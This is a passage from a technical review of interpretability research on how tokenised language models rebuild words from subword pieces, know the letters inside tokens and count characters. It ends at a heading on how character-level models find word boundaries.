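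Later parts of the network appear to use the assembled word. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identifies attention heads that copy words by meaning, for instance in translation, and finds that they attend to the ends of multi-token words.

### How attention finds the other pieces

Kaplan and colleagues measured attention in 5,571 two-token words. In layers 1 and 2, the second token attended to the first more strongly than a single-token word attends to what precedes it. From layer 3 to layer 17, the second token attended to the first less strongly. This is consistent with early layers gathering the pieces and later layers working on the result.

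High attention to the token next door could simply reflect a general preference for neighbours. Go Kamoda and colleagues, in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, separated the two influences in the first layer of GPT-2 small, using only its weights. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the row for each token, so its attention scores can be broken down into contributions from the tokens, from their positions, and from combinations of the two. The contribution from the tokens alone is

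(eᵢ W eⱼ) ÷ (σᵢ σⱼ)

where eᵢ and eⱼ are the rows for the current token and an earlier one, W combines the weights with which one attention head compares positions, and the σ terms are scale factors from the network's normalisation step.

Kamoda and colleagues could calculate this for every pair in the vocabulary without running the model on any text. With "iens" as the current token, one head gives its highest score out of 50,257 to " sap", as in "sapiens", and the next highest to "Al", as in "Aliens". With "Jackson", it favours "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". They also measured how well the scores pick out pairs that are common in web text, across the whole vocabulary. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen common pair scores higher than a randomly chosen uncommon one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This head averaged 0.88. Another averaged 0.40, because it mainly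 attends to copies of the current token. The contributions from position favour nearby tokens whatever they are, so the two influences together direct attention to tokens that are close by and likely to belong with the current one.

This result is limited because the measure gives common pairs high scores, whether they are pieces of a word or words in a name such as "Michael Jackson". Kamoda and colleagues also point out that a complete single-token word has no pieces to collect, so something must turn this attention off, but their analysis doesn't explain what.

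### Swapping pieces between words

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Benzi Busigin and Yuval Pinter used activation patching on pairs of artificially split words to find which parts of the network cause a word to appear. To measure success, they ran Llama2-7B once on the whole word as a single token and once on the split version, then compared the final hidden states of the two inputs at layer 30, the second-to-last layer. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity of these two states. It is 1 when the states point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

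The measure matches the model's behaviour fairly well. The most likely next token was the same as for the whole word in 78% of the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% of the lowest fifth. Grammar doesn't predict which splits succeed. The split ad+vanced works well, and the model continues it with words like "technology", but the more sensible-looking advance+d fails. The model continues it with "raft" or "iet", as if the "d" had started "draft" or "diet".

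Each pair consists of a split that succeeds and one that fails, with one piece in common.

| Pair | Piece in common | Canonicity of each | Gap closed by attention patch | Gap closed by feed-forward patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| po+or, err+or | last | 0.91, 0.48 | 53% (layer 1) | at most 28% (layer 2) |
| fo+lder, fo+od | first | 0.94, 0.51 | 1% (layer 1) | 53% (layer 1) |

When "poor" is split into po+or and "error" into err+or, the last position starts with the same vector, for "or". Any difference between the runs at that position must come from the first piece, and only attention can bring it there. Busigin and Pinter copied the output of attention at the last position from a successful run, such as po+or, into a failed one, such as err+or. They then let the model finish and measured how closely the result resembled the successful word, in this case "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, the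 average similarity was 0.44 without this patch and 0.69 with it. The successful splits themselves reached 0.91, so the patch closed 53% of the gap. Patches before layer 1 had no effect because no information from the first piece had arrived yet.

"Folder" and "food" start with the same piece, so attention brings almost the same information to the last position in both runs, and copying attention's output from one run to the other changes almost nothing. The runs differ in the vector for the last piece, which the feed-forward block in layer 1 combines with the information from attention. Copying that block's output closes 53% of the gap. The two 53% figures come from different sets of pairs, so they are not shares of the same total.

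Busigin and Pinter ran two controls. In the first, copying the attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8% of the gap, so the effect depends on which word the patch comes from. In the second, they applied the attention patch to pairs of ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat". This closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. Attention in layer 1 passes information between separate words too, but it has about eight times as much effect when it joins pieces of the same word.

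Attention only partly rebuilds the word. Three attention heads account for most of the effect, and their output has a cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the word's row in the embedding table. This output shifts the representation slightly toward the word, in a way specific to the first piece, and the feed-forward block does much of the remaining rebuilding.

### Longer words and other models

Busigin and Pinter also split words into up to six pieces and replaced the whole hidden state at the last position, one layer at a time. For words in two pieces, this closed at least 80% of the gap by layer 2. Words in three pieces didn't reach 80% until layer 5, three layers later, but words in six pieces needed only one more layer than that.

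The middle pieces of a word pass information along to the last one. In ant+ic+ipa+tion and part+ic+ipa+tion, only the first piece differs, so the last position needs information from it to tell the words apart. Replacing the hidden states at the middle positions with those from the failed run lowered canonicity at the last position by as much as 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. Each middle position matters for two or three layers, starting about one layer later than the position before it.

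All twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested use attention to move information between tokens and feed-forward blocks to combine it. The depth at which this happens varies with the position encoding, which represents the order of the tokens. A model with learned absolute encoding, such as GPT-2, adds a separate vector for each position. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares, so the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens. ALiBi lowers the score in proportion to that distance.

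| Position encoding | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Each number is the first layer at which replacing the hidden state closes at least 80% of the gap. Grouping the models by size, training data or tokeniser doesn't produce the same split. For example, GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokeniser and a training corpus, but GPT-J, which has rotary encoding, reaches the threshold at layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which has learned positions, reaches it at layer 5. Busigin and Pinter suggest, but haven't tested, that distance-based encoding lets an attention head pick out the previous token immediately, whereas a model with learned positions first has to identify which token that is.

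The weights in GPT-2's first layer already link "iens" to "sap", but in two larger versions of GPT-2, replacing the hidden state after layer 1 closes only 2.3% of the gap. In those models, at least, later layers add most of what determines whether the word succeeds.

The outcome can still be predicted from an early layer. Busigin and Pinter took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, and subtracted the average hidden state of one group from that of the other. A new state's position along the resulting direction shows which group it probably belongs to. At layer 2 of Llama2-7B, the AUROC was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. Across all twelve models, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words. The test leaves out the middle 60% of splits, where success is hardest to predict, so a detector used on all splits would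 be less accurate.

### Looked up or composed?

Kaplan and colleagues describe the feed-forward blocks as retrieving words from memory. They build on research that treats each block as a collection of keys and values, in which an input that matches a key causes the block to add the corresponding value to the hidden state. In their experiments with typos, they could decode the correct word from the output of the feed-forward blocks a few layers before they could decode it from the hidden state.

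They then removed the outputs that decoded to the full word, which affected about 5% of layers. Before the removal, they could decode 85% of words such as eat+ing from the hidden state. Afterwards, they could decode 18%. Removing the same number of outputs at random had little effect. Part of this result is built into the method, because they used the same decoding to choose which outputs to remove and to measure success. Their test on capital cities is more convincing because it measures the model's answers. With the country's name split in two, Llama2-7B named the right capital 88% of the time. Random removals reduced this to 74%, and removing the outputs that decoded to the country reduced it to 41%.

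Busigin and Pinter conclude that the feed-forward block in layer 1 composes the word continuously from the signal and the last piece, rather than through a discrete lookup. They multiplied the block's output by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at 0 to 0.95 at the normal value of 1, then declined. They argue that a lookup would have produced a step.

This experiment is inconclusive because it changes the block's output after the block has computed it. If the block had found "poor" in a list and fetched a stored vector, multiplying that vector by a growing factor would also move the hidden state smoothly towards "poor". A better test would change the block's input in small steps, say from the signal for "po" to the signal for "err", and look for a jump in the output.

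The disagreement is also narrower than it first appears. Kaplan and colleagues call the lexicon "soft", meaning that, unlike a key-value dictionary, it combines several vectors, perhaps from several layers. But any account needs some kind of storage. Feucht and colleagues give the example of "patrolling", which Llama2-7B receives as pat+rolling. No general rule for combining the meanings of "pat" and "rolling" would produce the meaning of "patrolling", so the weights must contain something about that word. Researchers don't yet know whether each word has its own entry, which they could find and edit, or whether many words share the same weights.

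Models may differ in how they rebuild words from pieces. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, compared combinations of subwords with whole words, layer by layer, in five families of models. The families fell into three groups, which the paper attributes to different ways of composing words. The common pattern in Busigin and Pinter's twelve models doesn't rule this out, since models could use attention and feed-forward blocks in the same order and still do different things with them.

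### Tokenised models given single letters

Rebuilding a word is hardest when every letter is a separate piece. A tokeniser's vocabulary includes single characters, so researchers can skip the merges and give a model "newest" as n+e+w+e+s+t. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with three chat models on 20 benchmarks, and also tried random splits. The models had trained on normally tokenised text and received no further training for the test.

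| Model | Score kept with random splits | Score kept with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, seem to have some of this ability, although they write poorly when given a prompt in single characters. They produce text like "I aam glade tio hear", and at best about 32% of the words in their output were on a list of common English words. But the base version of Llama-3.1-8B could repeat a word it had received in unusual pieces 90.8% of the time, compared with 92.0% for the chat version. Both versions did about as well as guessing when they had to distinguish an unusual split from a real spelling mistake.

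Zheng and colleagues infer that both the base and chat models recognise the words but treat the text as badly misspelt. The base model then continues in the same style, while the chat model has learned to answer in clean prose however the question looks. To find the source of this difference, they fine-tuned a small base model on instructions and varied the training. The model became robust only when the training used real instructions and a template that separated the question from the answer. Models therefore learn to recognise words from unusual pieces during ordinary pretraining, before they learn to respond fluently to them.

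A model doesn't always perform best with the tokeniser's usual split, even though it trained on it. Splitting the input into single characters raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at choosing the right description of a piece of code from 68.6% to 82.9%. Grouping the digits of long numbers in threes from the right instead of from the left raised its accuracy in arithmetic from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Tests in English may overstate how well these models handle unusual splits. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports similar tests in 27 languages. When text was split into single characters, Llama-3.1-8B lost 41% of its normal score on average, Gemma-3-12B 21% and Qwen3-8B 16%. Unusual splits did more harm in languages that the tokeniser already cuts into more pieces per word. These languages tend to have less training text, so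 the model has had fewer chances to learn each word, even though it gets more practice at assembling words from pieces. Fine-tuning on several tokenisations of English text made the models more robust in other languages too, which suggests that at least part of the skill is general.

### Recovering words from letters

A model that answers questions in single characters might rebuild the words first, or it might work from the letters in some other way. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, argue that it rebuilds the words. They gave models multiple-choice questions one character at a time. At every position and layer, they listed the five tokens whose rows in the embedding table best matched the hidden state. Their recovery score for a layer is

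number of normal tokens that appear on any list ÷ number of normal tokens in the text

counting each distinct token once. The table gives the score in the best layer, over four benchmarks.

| Model | Tokens recovered | Accuracy lost with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96–97% | 3.5–7.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51–55% | 2.3–9.1 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56–71% | 30.8–35.8 points |

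Every model recovers at least half of the tokens, but the share a model recovers is a poor predictor of how much accuracy it loses. Qwen recovers the fewest tokens and loses little accuracy, while Llama recovers more and loses over 30 points. Mistral-7B has a recovery pattern similar to Qwen's, but it loses 58.4 points on one benchmark where Qwen loses 2.3. Recovery predicts accuracy loss better within a model family. On the same benchmark, Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters lose 24.5, 6.7 and 2.3 points respectively, and the larger models recover more tokens in their early layers.

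The score can overstate recovery in several ways. A question of 100 characters produces up to 500 guesses per layer, and a correct guess counts wherever it occurs. Punctuation marks are the same token in both versions of the text, so the model doesn't have to rebuild them. Some matches may also be predictions, because Gemma uses the same table to represent its input and choose its output. A state just after "natural" could match "gas" because that word is likely to come next.

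Yang and colleagues addressed part of this with a stricter score, which counts a token only if it appears on a list at one of its own letters. The scores fell slightly, but the pattern across the layers stayed the same. It also held when they changed the list length from five to anything between one and twenty. A match at the "g" of "gas" could still be a guess at the word, but such guesses seem unlikely to explain most of the result. Qwen recovers 86% of two-letter tokens but only 39% of those with five or more letters.

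To test whether the models use the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed them from the hidden states. If w is the output vector for a token, and h is the hidden state at one of its letters, they replaced h with

h − (h · w) w

When w has length 1, this deletes the part of h that points in the direction of w and leaves the rest. They did this for all the letters of each token, from a chosen layer to the end of the network. Accuracy fell sharply when the deletion started in the early layers but changed little when it started later. In Llama-3.2-3B, only about a quarter of the tokens are recoverable in the early layers, but deletion there caused much of the drop in accuracy. Most of the others become recoverable later, when deletion has little effect.

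This is weaker evidence than the patching experiments on split words, because Yang and colleagues report no control in which they removed a random direction, or the direction of some other word, from the same letters. The control matters because an intervention that starts earlier also acts on more layers, and might do more damage for that reason alone. Even untargeted interventions can do harm. Kaplan and colleagues' random removals lowered performance on the capital-city question by 14 points.

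The masking experiment is more informative. Yang and colleagues prevented the letters of each token from attending to one another and left all other attention unchanged. Blocking this attention in the early layers reduced accuracy much more than blocking it only in later layers. Blocking it in just the first five layers lowered the recovery score for every model and benchmark.

They then applied the mask only to the letters of "France" in a question about its capital. The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, and the model gave most of the rest to other cities, including Rome at 0.17 and Berlin at 0.12. It still treated the question as one about a capital city, but mostly failed to identify the country. This is a single example, but it is the result one would expect if the model has to combine letters into a word before it can retrieve facts about that word.

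### Assembling known words and discovering new ones

Tokenised models therefore still do some segmentation in their layers, where researchers can block it, patch it and observe when it fails. However, the experiments with letters make segmentation easier for the model in two ways. The spaces between words stay in the input, so the network doesn't have to discover where words begin. It also has a row for "France", so it only has to connect six letters to a unit that the tokeniser had already chosen.

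A word like "northeastern" is closer to the character-level case, because Llama2-7B has no token for the whole word and had to learn it from the fragments n, ort, he and astern. The evidence is weakest for such words. Measuring canonicity requires a single-token version for comparison, so Busigin and Pinter had to exclude them, and Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test fails on more than a fifth of them. Models trained on bytes also combine letters into word-like units, and they have to learn every word from smaller pieces.

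## What tokenised models know about the letters inside a token

A token's ID number doesn't show its letters, yet many tokenised models can spell. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave Llama3-8B three examples such as "hello : h e l l o" and then a new token to spell. The model correctly spelled 94.4% of about 19,700 tokens, each at least five letters long. It received each token as a single symbol, so it must have learned the spellings from its training text.

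### Letters in the embedding table

A token's spelling doesn't depend on context, so the embedding table is a natural place to look for it. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a small character-level model to spell a token from its embedding. They trained this probe on 32,000 tokens and tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled 32.9% of the test tokens exactly for GPT-2 Medium and 40.9% for an Arabic model. With random vectors in place of the embeddings, it spelled none correctly.

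Some of this success came from near-duplicates. *Kronecker Embeddings* compares embedding rows in six models of 135 million to 671 billion parameters. The rows nearest to "run" mostly belong to the same word with a capital letter, a space or a punctuation mark, while "running" and "ran" are further away. A probe trained on "Run" can therefore spell " run" by recognising a similar vector. To guard against this, Itzhak and Levy removed the 20 nearest neighbours of every test token from the training set, along with other forms of the same word. The score for GPT-2 fell by about half, to 16.5%.

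In *What do tokens know about their characters*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) trained a probe for each letter of the alphabet to decide whether a token contains that letter, using equal numbers of tokens with and without it. They reported an average score of 93.7 for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, where guessing would score about 50.

That figure is probably too high. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, point out that it matches the score for the letter "z" alone. Kaushal and Mahowald's breakdown supports the correction, since vowels score 83 to 86 and the easiest letters score just over 93. When Sato and Sasano repeated the test over the whole alphabet, they got 88.0% for GPT-J. They also noticed that long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can do fairly well by detecting length. When they matched the lengths,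 GPT-J scored 84.0%, GPT-2 75.5% and BERT 67.1%. The rows contain information about letters, but much less than a complete spelling.

### Where the clues come from

One source is that the tokeniser splits the same word in different ways. Kaushal and Mahowald give the example of "dictionary" in GPT's tokeniser:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| " dictionary" (with a space before it) | dictionary |
| "dictionary" (without a space) | d + ictionary |
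| " dictionaries" | diction + aries |
| "dicionary" (a typo) | d + icion + ary |

All four occur in similar contexts, so a model predicts better if it treats them as related. It could learn each relation separately, but knowing the letters would let it relate them all, including splits it has never seen. Kaushal and Mahowald estimate that a long word like this one, with its inflected forms and misspellings, is split in more than 200 different ways in a sixth of the Pile, a large training corpus.

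They tested the idea on simple word vectors, which a program learns from neighbouring words without transformer layers. When they split 5% of words at random, the probe's score rose as expected, but only from 63.2 to 66.0. When they split half, it fell to 62.3, perhaps because each token then became too rare in their small corpus.

A model can also guess some letters from a word's grammatical category. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do. GPT-J's probe was most confident that "lly", " selectively", " subtly" and " mechanically" contained a "y". But a probe that received only grammatical categories scored 61.2, so grammar can't account for most of what the rows contain.

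Kaushal and Mahowald's results suggest that the most obvious source, text that spells words out, such as "t h e", or alphabetical lists, is not the main source of the letter information in a model's embeddings. If it were, the probe should have done best on common tokens, which people presumably spell out most often, and on first letters, which alphabetical lists reveal. It did slightly worse on common tokens and only slightly better on first letters than on second ones. Spelled-out text could still teach a model how to spell, which is separate from what its embedding table contains.

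Sato and Sasano separated some of these sources by training the same 12-layer model on altered versions of a web corpus. In one version, they gave each vocabulary item one fixed random spelling. In another, they replaced every letter at random each time it occurred, which destroyed the words. The table shows how often a probe then correctly judged whether a token contained a given letter.

| Training text | Subword tokens | Whole words as tokens |
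|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Fixed random spellings | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Random letters every time | 58.2% | 50.0% |

When tokens are whole words with arbitrary spellings, the probe does no better than guessing. It does better on English because English spelling is not entirely arbitrary. Words beginning with "sl", such as "slip" and "slide", often have related meanings, and endings such as "-ed" and "-ly" have grammatical functions. Removing the endings from the training text lowered the probe's score by 3 to 4 points.

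The 58.2% for random letters is surprising, because that text has no words or grammar to learn. The information comes from the tokeniser's merges, which rule out neighbours such as new+est in the toy vocabulary. In general, whether the tokeniser splits text at a given point depends partly on the letters on either side, so which tokens occur next to each other gives some information about their letters. Sato and Sasano confirmed this with a tokeniser whose merges they wrote themselves. The probe scored 62.4% on random letters, and 50.1% after they replaced each token with a random one of the same length, which removed any trace of the merges.

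English spelling rules add to this. Sato and Sasano also cut ordinary text into groups of three letters, so that "enterprise" became ent+erp+ris+e. The probe was at chance on pieces that begin a word but reached 80.3% on later pieces, because the letters before a piece limit what it can contain.

These clues are strongest for short tokens and weakest for long ones, which are more often whole words. With ordinary English and the usual tokeniser, the probe scored 80.4% on tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% on those of seven or more. Long tokens therefore save the network the most steps, but their letters are the hardest to recover from their rows.

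### The first letter and the rest

Hiraoka and Inui trained a separate probe for each of the first five letters of a token. In Llama3-8B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the probe predicted the first letter correctly from the token's embedding row more than 80% of the time, but accuracy fell with each later position. The accuracy of the models' own spelling fell much less, so their layers must contribute something that the probe can't recover from the row. A fourth model, Amber-6.7B, had much less information even about first letters, and it spelled 58.9% of its tokens correctly.

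They then probed the hidden states in each layer while the models were spelling, such as the state after "token : t o", from which the model predicts "k". In Llama3-8B, the probe's accuracy rose sharply a little before the middle of the network and was almost perfect at the end. They conclude that the layers reconstruct the later letters instead of reading them from the embedding table.

The probes don't show how the layers do this, because a model about to write "k" must have "k" in its state near the output, wherever the knowledge came from. Hiraoka and Inui test the probes on the embedding table with new tokens, so those probes can only detect a way of encoding letters that many tokens share. A row might only identify the token, and the feed-forward blocks might then supply its spelling as a separately stored fact. In that case, the layers would be retrieving the letters rather than reconstructing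 them.

### When a token's feature absorbs its first letter

A token's first letter is easy to check, so it is a useful test for sparse autoencoders, the networks that rewrite hidden states as a sum of features. *A is for Absorption* (2024) searches autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma models for features that detect a first letter. Many features appear to do this, but none of the autoencoders does it as well as a simple linear probe on the same hidden states.

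One reason is an effect the paper calls absorption. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for words that begin with "s" and another for the token "short". Both apply to "short", but training favours few active features, so the autoencoder can include the "begins with s" direction in the feature for "short" and leave the general feature off. The general feature then detects most words that begin with "s" but misses "short" for no obvious reason. In a case study, *A is for Absorption* finds that the model's output depends on first-letter information in the absorbing feature while the first-letter feature is inactive. Adjusting the autoencoder's settings reduces absorption but doesn't eliminate it.

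*Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same test and describes how to measure the effect. Researchers train a linear classifier to find the direction for a letter, select the features that best detect the letter, and count the cases those features miss. They also check whether the autoencoder has split the letter over several features, and count it as split if adding another feature raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03.

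Dooms and Wilhelm's finding that many features mainly follow single tokens makes absorption more of a concern, because each such feature can absorb facts about its token that a researcher would expect to find elsewhere. If the "s" feature is inactive on "short", a researcher might conclude that the model has no information about the first letter, even though the linear probe would find it.

### Learning letters from scratch

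Chat models became well known for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues, 2025) attributes such failures to how rarely people write about which letters a word contains, since readers can see them. A model that receives only tokens therefore gets little evidence about the letters. The paper compares this to common-sense facts, which people also seldom state.

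They studied the problem with 19 artificial tasks, none of which involved counting. Twelve tasks manipulated letters, for example by removing every "r" or reversing each word, and seven manipulated whole words. Each vocabulary consisted of single characters and between 256 and 32,768 random strings. All the strings in a vocabulary had the same length, which was four, six or eight letters. Each string was one token, but when a task altered a string, the result appeared as single letters. A model could therefore learn a token's letters only by comparing inputs with outputs over many examples.

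A standard transformer with 10 million parameters learned the letter tasks late and suddenly, and larger vocabularies and longer tokens delayed learning further. Cosma and colleagues call the training step at which accuracy first passes 0.5% the emergence point. They also tested a model with one small transformer layer added to read the characters of each token. The main network can attend to this layer's output but still reads and predicts tokens. The table gives the emergence point for four-letter tokens.

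| Vocabulary | Parameters | Standard model | With character module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 10 million | after 750,000 | 77,000 |
| 8,192 | 45 million | 180,000 | 53,000 |
| 8,192 | 150 million | 81,000 | 20,000 |
| 16,384 | 10 million | after 750,000 | 110,000 |
| 16,384 | 45 million | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 16,384 | 150 million | 110,000 | 45,000 |

The module adds about a million parameters. With the smaller vocabulary, a 10-million-parameter model with the module learns the tasks about as early as a standard model 15 times its size. In this table, doubling the vocabulary delays learning in models with the module at two of the three model sizes, although Cosma and colleagues describe the point at which these models learn the tasks as independent of vocabulary size.

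The delay in the standard model fits a theory of how networks learn which properties belong to which concepts. Here the concepts are tokens and the properties are letters. Training gradually links the two, and the model begins to generalise once there are enough links. The theory predicts that the emergence point grows with the square root of the vocabulary size, so doubling the vocabulary should multiply it by 1.41. In the table, the factor is 1.44 at 45 million parameters and 1.36 at 150 million.

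The suddenness may partly reflect the scoring, which requires the whole answer to be correct. Each input has 16 strings, so reversing an input of four-letter strings means getting 64 letters right. A model with 95% accuracy per letter would score about 4%, and one with 99% accuracy would score 53%. Cosma and colleagues reply that earlier work found the same turning points with more gradual measures.

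Random strings also lack most of the clues that Sato and Sasano identified, because they have no grammar or spelling rules and the tokeniser never splits them into larger pieces. When Cosma and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences and the GPT-2 and Llama 2 tokenisers, the small standard model never learned the letter tasks, although natural text should be easier because it has more of these clues. The model with the module did learn them. Llama3-8B's 94.4% shows that far larger models trained on far more text can overcome this difficulty.

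It is less clear whether a model needs to know spelling for ordinary prediction. Itzhak and Levy trained an embedding table to contain each token's spelling before they trained the rest of RoBERTa-Large. After 1,000 steps, the model's validation loss never differed by more than 0.01 from that of a model whose table started with random rows. *Kronecker Embeddings* reports a benefit from a different method, which replaces the table with a single learned projection of vectors computed from each token's bytes and their positions. This lowered the loss of a 124-million-parameter model by 2.5%. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the standard model used the same table for input and output, while the new one needed a separate output table.

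### Spelling a word and editing it

CUTE, a benchmark that Edman, Schmid and Fraser published in 2024, tests whether a model can spell and manipulate text. The model may have to spell "there", put "t h e" back together, or add an "l" after every "t" in "little", which gives "litltlle". In other questions, the model has to make the same kinds of edits to whole words in a sentence.

Wang and colleagues used 19 versions of these tasks to compare their byte-level and subword models. At each size, the two kinds of model had trained on about the same amount of text. The byte-level models averaged more than 99%, compared with 69.9% to 80.8% for the subword models. Grouping the 19 scores by type shows where the difference arises. The first three columns of scores are for the subword models.

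| Parameters | Letters in real words | Letters in random strings | Whole words | Subword average | Byte-level average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 34.5% | 85.7% | 97.3% | 69.9% | 99.2% |
| 400 million | 36.8% | 85.4% | 97.9% | 70.8% | 99.2% |
| 700 million | 41.0% | 87.3% | 97.9% | 73.0% | 99.5% |
| 1 billion | 44.5% | 92.6% | 98.5% | 76.4% | 99.6% |
| 3 billion | 52.1% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 80.8% | 99.9% |

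The subword models understand the instructions, since they can apply them to words and to random strings. But the largest one inserts letters correctly in 95.1% of random strings and only 31.5% of real words. A tokeniser usually cuts a random string such as "bdj" into single letters or very short pieces, so the model receives most of the letters directly, while a real word is often a single token. Random strings may also be easier if they are shorter.

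Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of model on CUTE-style tasks before measuring all these scores. The byte-level models also used more computation for the same text and were trained with some extra methods. It's hard to see how either difference could explain a gap that almost disappears when the subword models are given the letters.

Spelling and editing are different skills for a subword model. The 3-billion-parameter model spells 81.8% of real words correctly, but it swaps letters correctly in only 18.0% and deletes them correctly in 41.1%. It would probably do better if it could write the letters out first, but the prompts ask for the final answer alone. The model inserts letters correctly in random strings 95.1% of the time and puts separated letters back together correctly 82.0% of the time. If errors in spelling, inserting and rejoining were independent, doing the three steps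 in order would succeed about 64% of the time, twice as often as inserting letters into a word directly.

### Counting letters

Small models without this kind of practice do badly at counting letters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on how often a letter occurs in a word. The models scored close to the 33% that random guessing would give. The Gemma and Qwen models almost always gave the same answer, typically "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts.

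By late 2025, leading chat models had become better at spelling questions but were still unreliable. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the best models answered the plain "strawberry" question correctly in November 2025, but small changes to it still caused errors in ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. Gemini answered incorrectly when the question included an extra "r" in "strawberry" and a stray parenthesis. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question itself, in which case a correct answer would be weak evidence that a model can spell. The paper's examples are screenshots chosen from a few attempts, so they don't give an error rate, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

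Reasoning step by step should help, because a model that writes out a word's letters then has them in its context as separate tokens. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) prints a reasoning trace in which a model first estimates that "strawberry" has eight letters, then writes it as s, t, r, a, w, b, r, e, r and counts nine. On its next attempt it spells the word correctly but still gives nine. It reaches ten only when it numbers each letter as it writes, and even then it returns to its first estimate and raises the possibility that it has the wrong word. Writing the letters out turns the problem into ordinary counting, but the model still has to produce the correct spelling and use the result instead of its earlier estimate.

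### Counting characters to the end of a line

Models do much better at detecting when a line is full, a character-level task that occurs often in ordinary text. Source code, emails and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a model has to do this to predict where their lines break. Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on prose they had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the line breaks correctly.

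In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, the limit is 50 characters per line and the line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding " aluminum" would make 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits. The model therefore needs the number of characters so far, the line width and the length of a word it hasn't yet written, none of which it receives directly.

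The calculation starts in the embedding table, whose rows contain information about each token's length. Attention heads in the first layer then estimate how far along the line the current token is. Near the start of a line, each head attends to the previous line break. After some number of tokens, it spreads its attention over the most recent ones instead. This gives a rough character count, because tokens average about four characters. A head that switches after four tokens and then attends to up to eight recent ones would give an estimate of about 16 characters early in the line and about 48 later. The head then adjusts its estimate depending on whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

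The heads switch at different points, so together they cover the whole line. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads over the first two layers reach 0.97. Probes that pick out a single count after the second layer are still typically off by five characters.

The twisting curve that represents the counts from 1 to 150 takes up about six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues explain this as a compromise. If the counts lay on a straight line, the model would need very large values to keep 41 distinct from 42 over such a long range. A separate direction for every count would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends back and forth keeps neighbouring counts apart in much less space. It also lets attention heads shift every count by about the same amount by rotating the curve.

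The model uses such a rotation to detect the end of the line. The hidden state at each line break records the length of the preceding line on a similar curve. Some attention heads rotate the two curves so that a count lines up with a slightly larger line width. These heads then attend strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full. One head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can together.

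Later layers compare the space left on the line with the length of the likely next word. The model represents these two quantities along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues applied such a boundary to real text, it predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. When they deleted the directions that contain the character count, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break.

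The researchers noticed that some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to code, where it makes sense to start counting from that marker. So they inserted "@@" into the aluminum example. This drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction, even though the line length stayed the same. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect and left a line break as the most likely next token, but a few, mainly strings used in code such as "||" and ">>", badly disrupted the prediction. The strings that drew the most attention away from the line break also tended to change the prediction most.

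Training gives a tokenised model more regular feedback on a token's length than on its spelling, because every line break in wrapped text depends on character counts, while few sentences depend on which letters "strawberry" contains. A byte-level model could count characters by counting its own steps, but deciding whether a word fits on the line would be difficult. For "aluminum", it would have to anticipate the length of the whole word before predicting its first letter.

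## How character-level models find word boundaries

Spaces mark most word boundaries in ordinary English text. To test whether a character-level model can find words without them, researchers remove the spaces and train the model to predict the next letter in text like "thedogsatonthemat". Nothing in the training marks where words begin or end, but the first letter of a word is harder to predict than a letter in the middle of one, so a letter that the model finds hard to predict suggests that a new word has begun.

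### Predictable inside a word, uncertain after it

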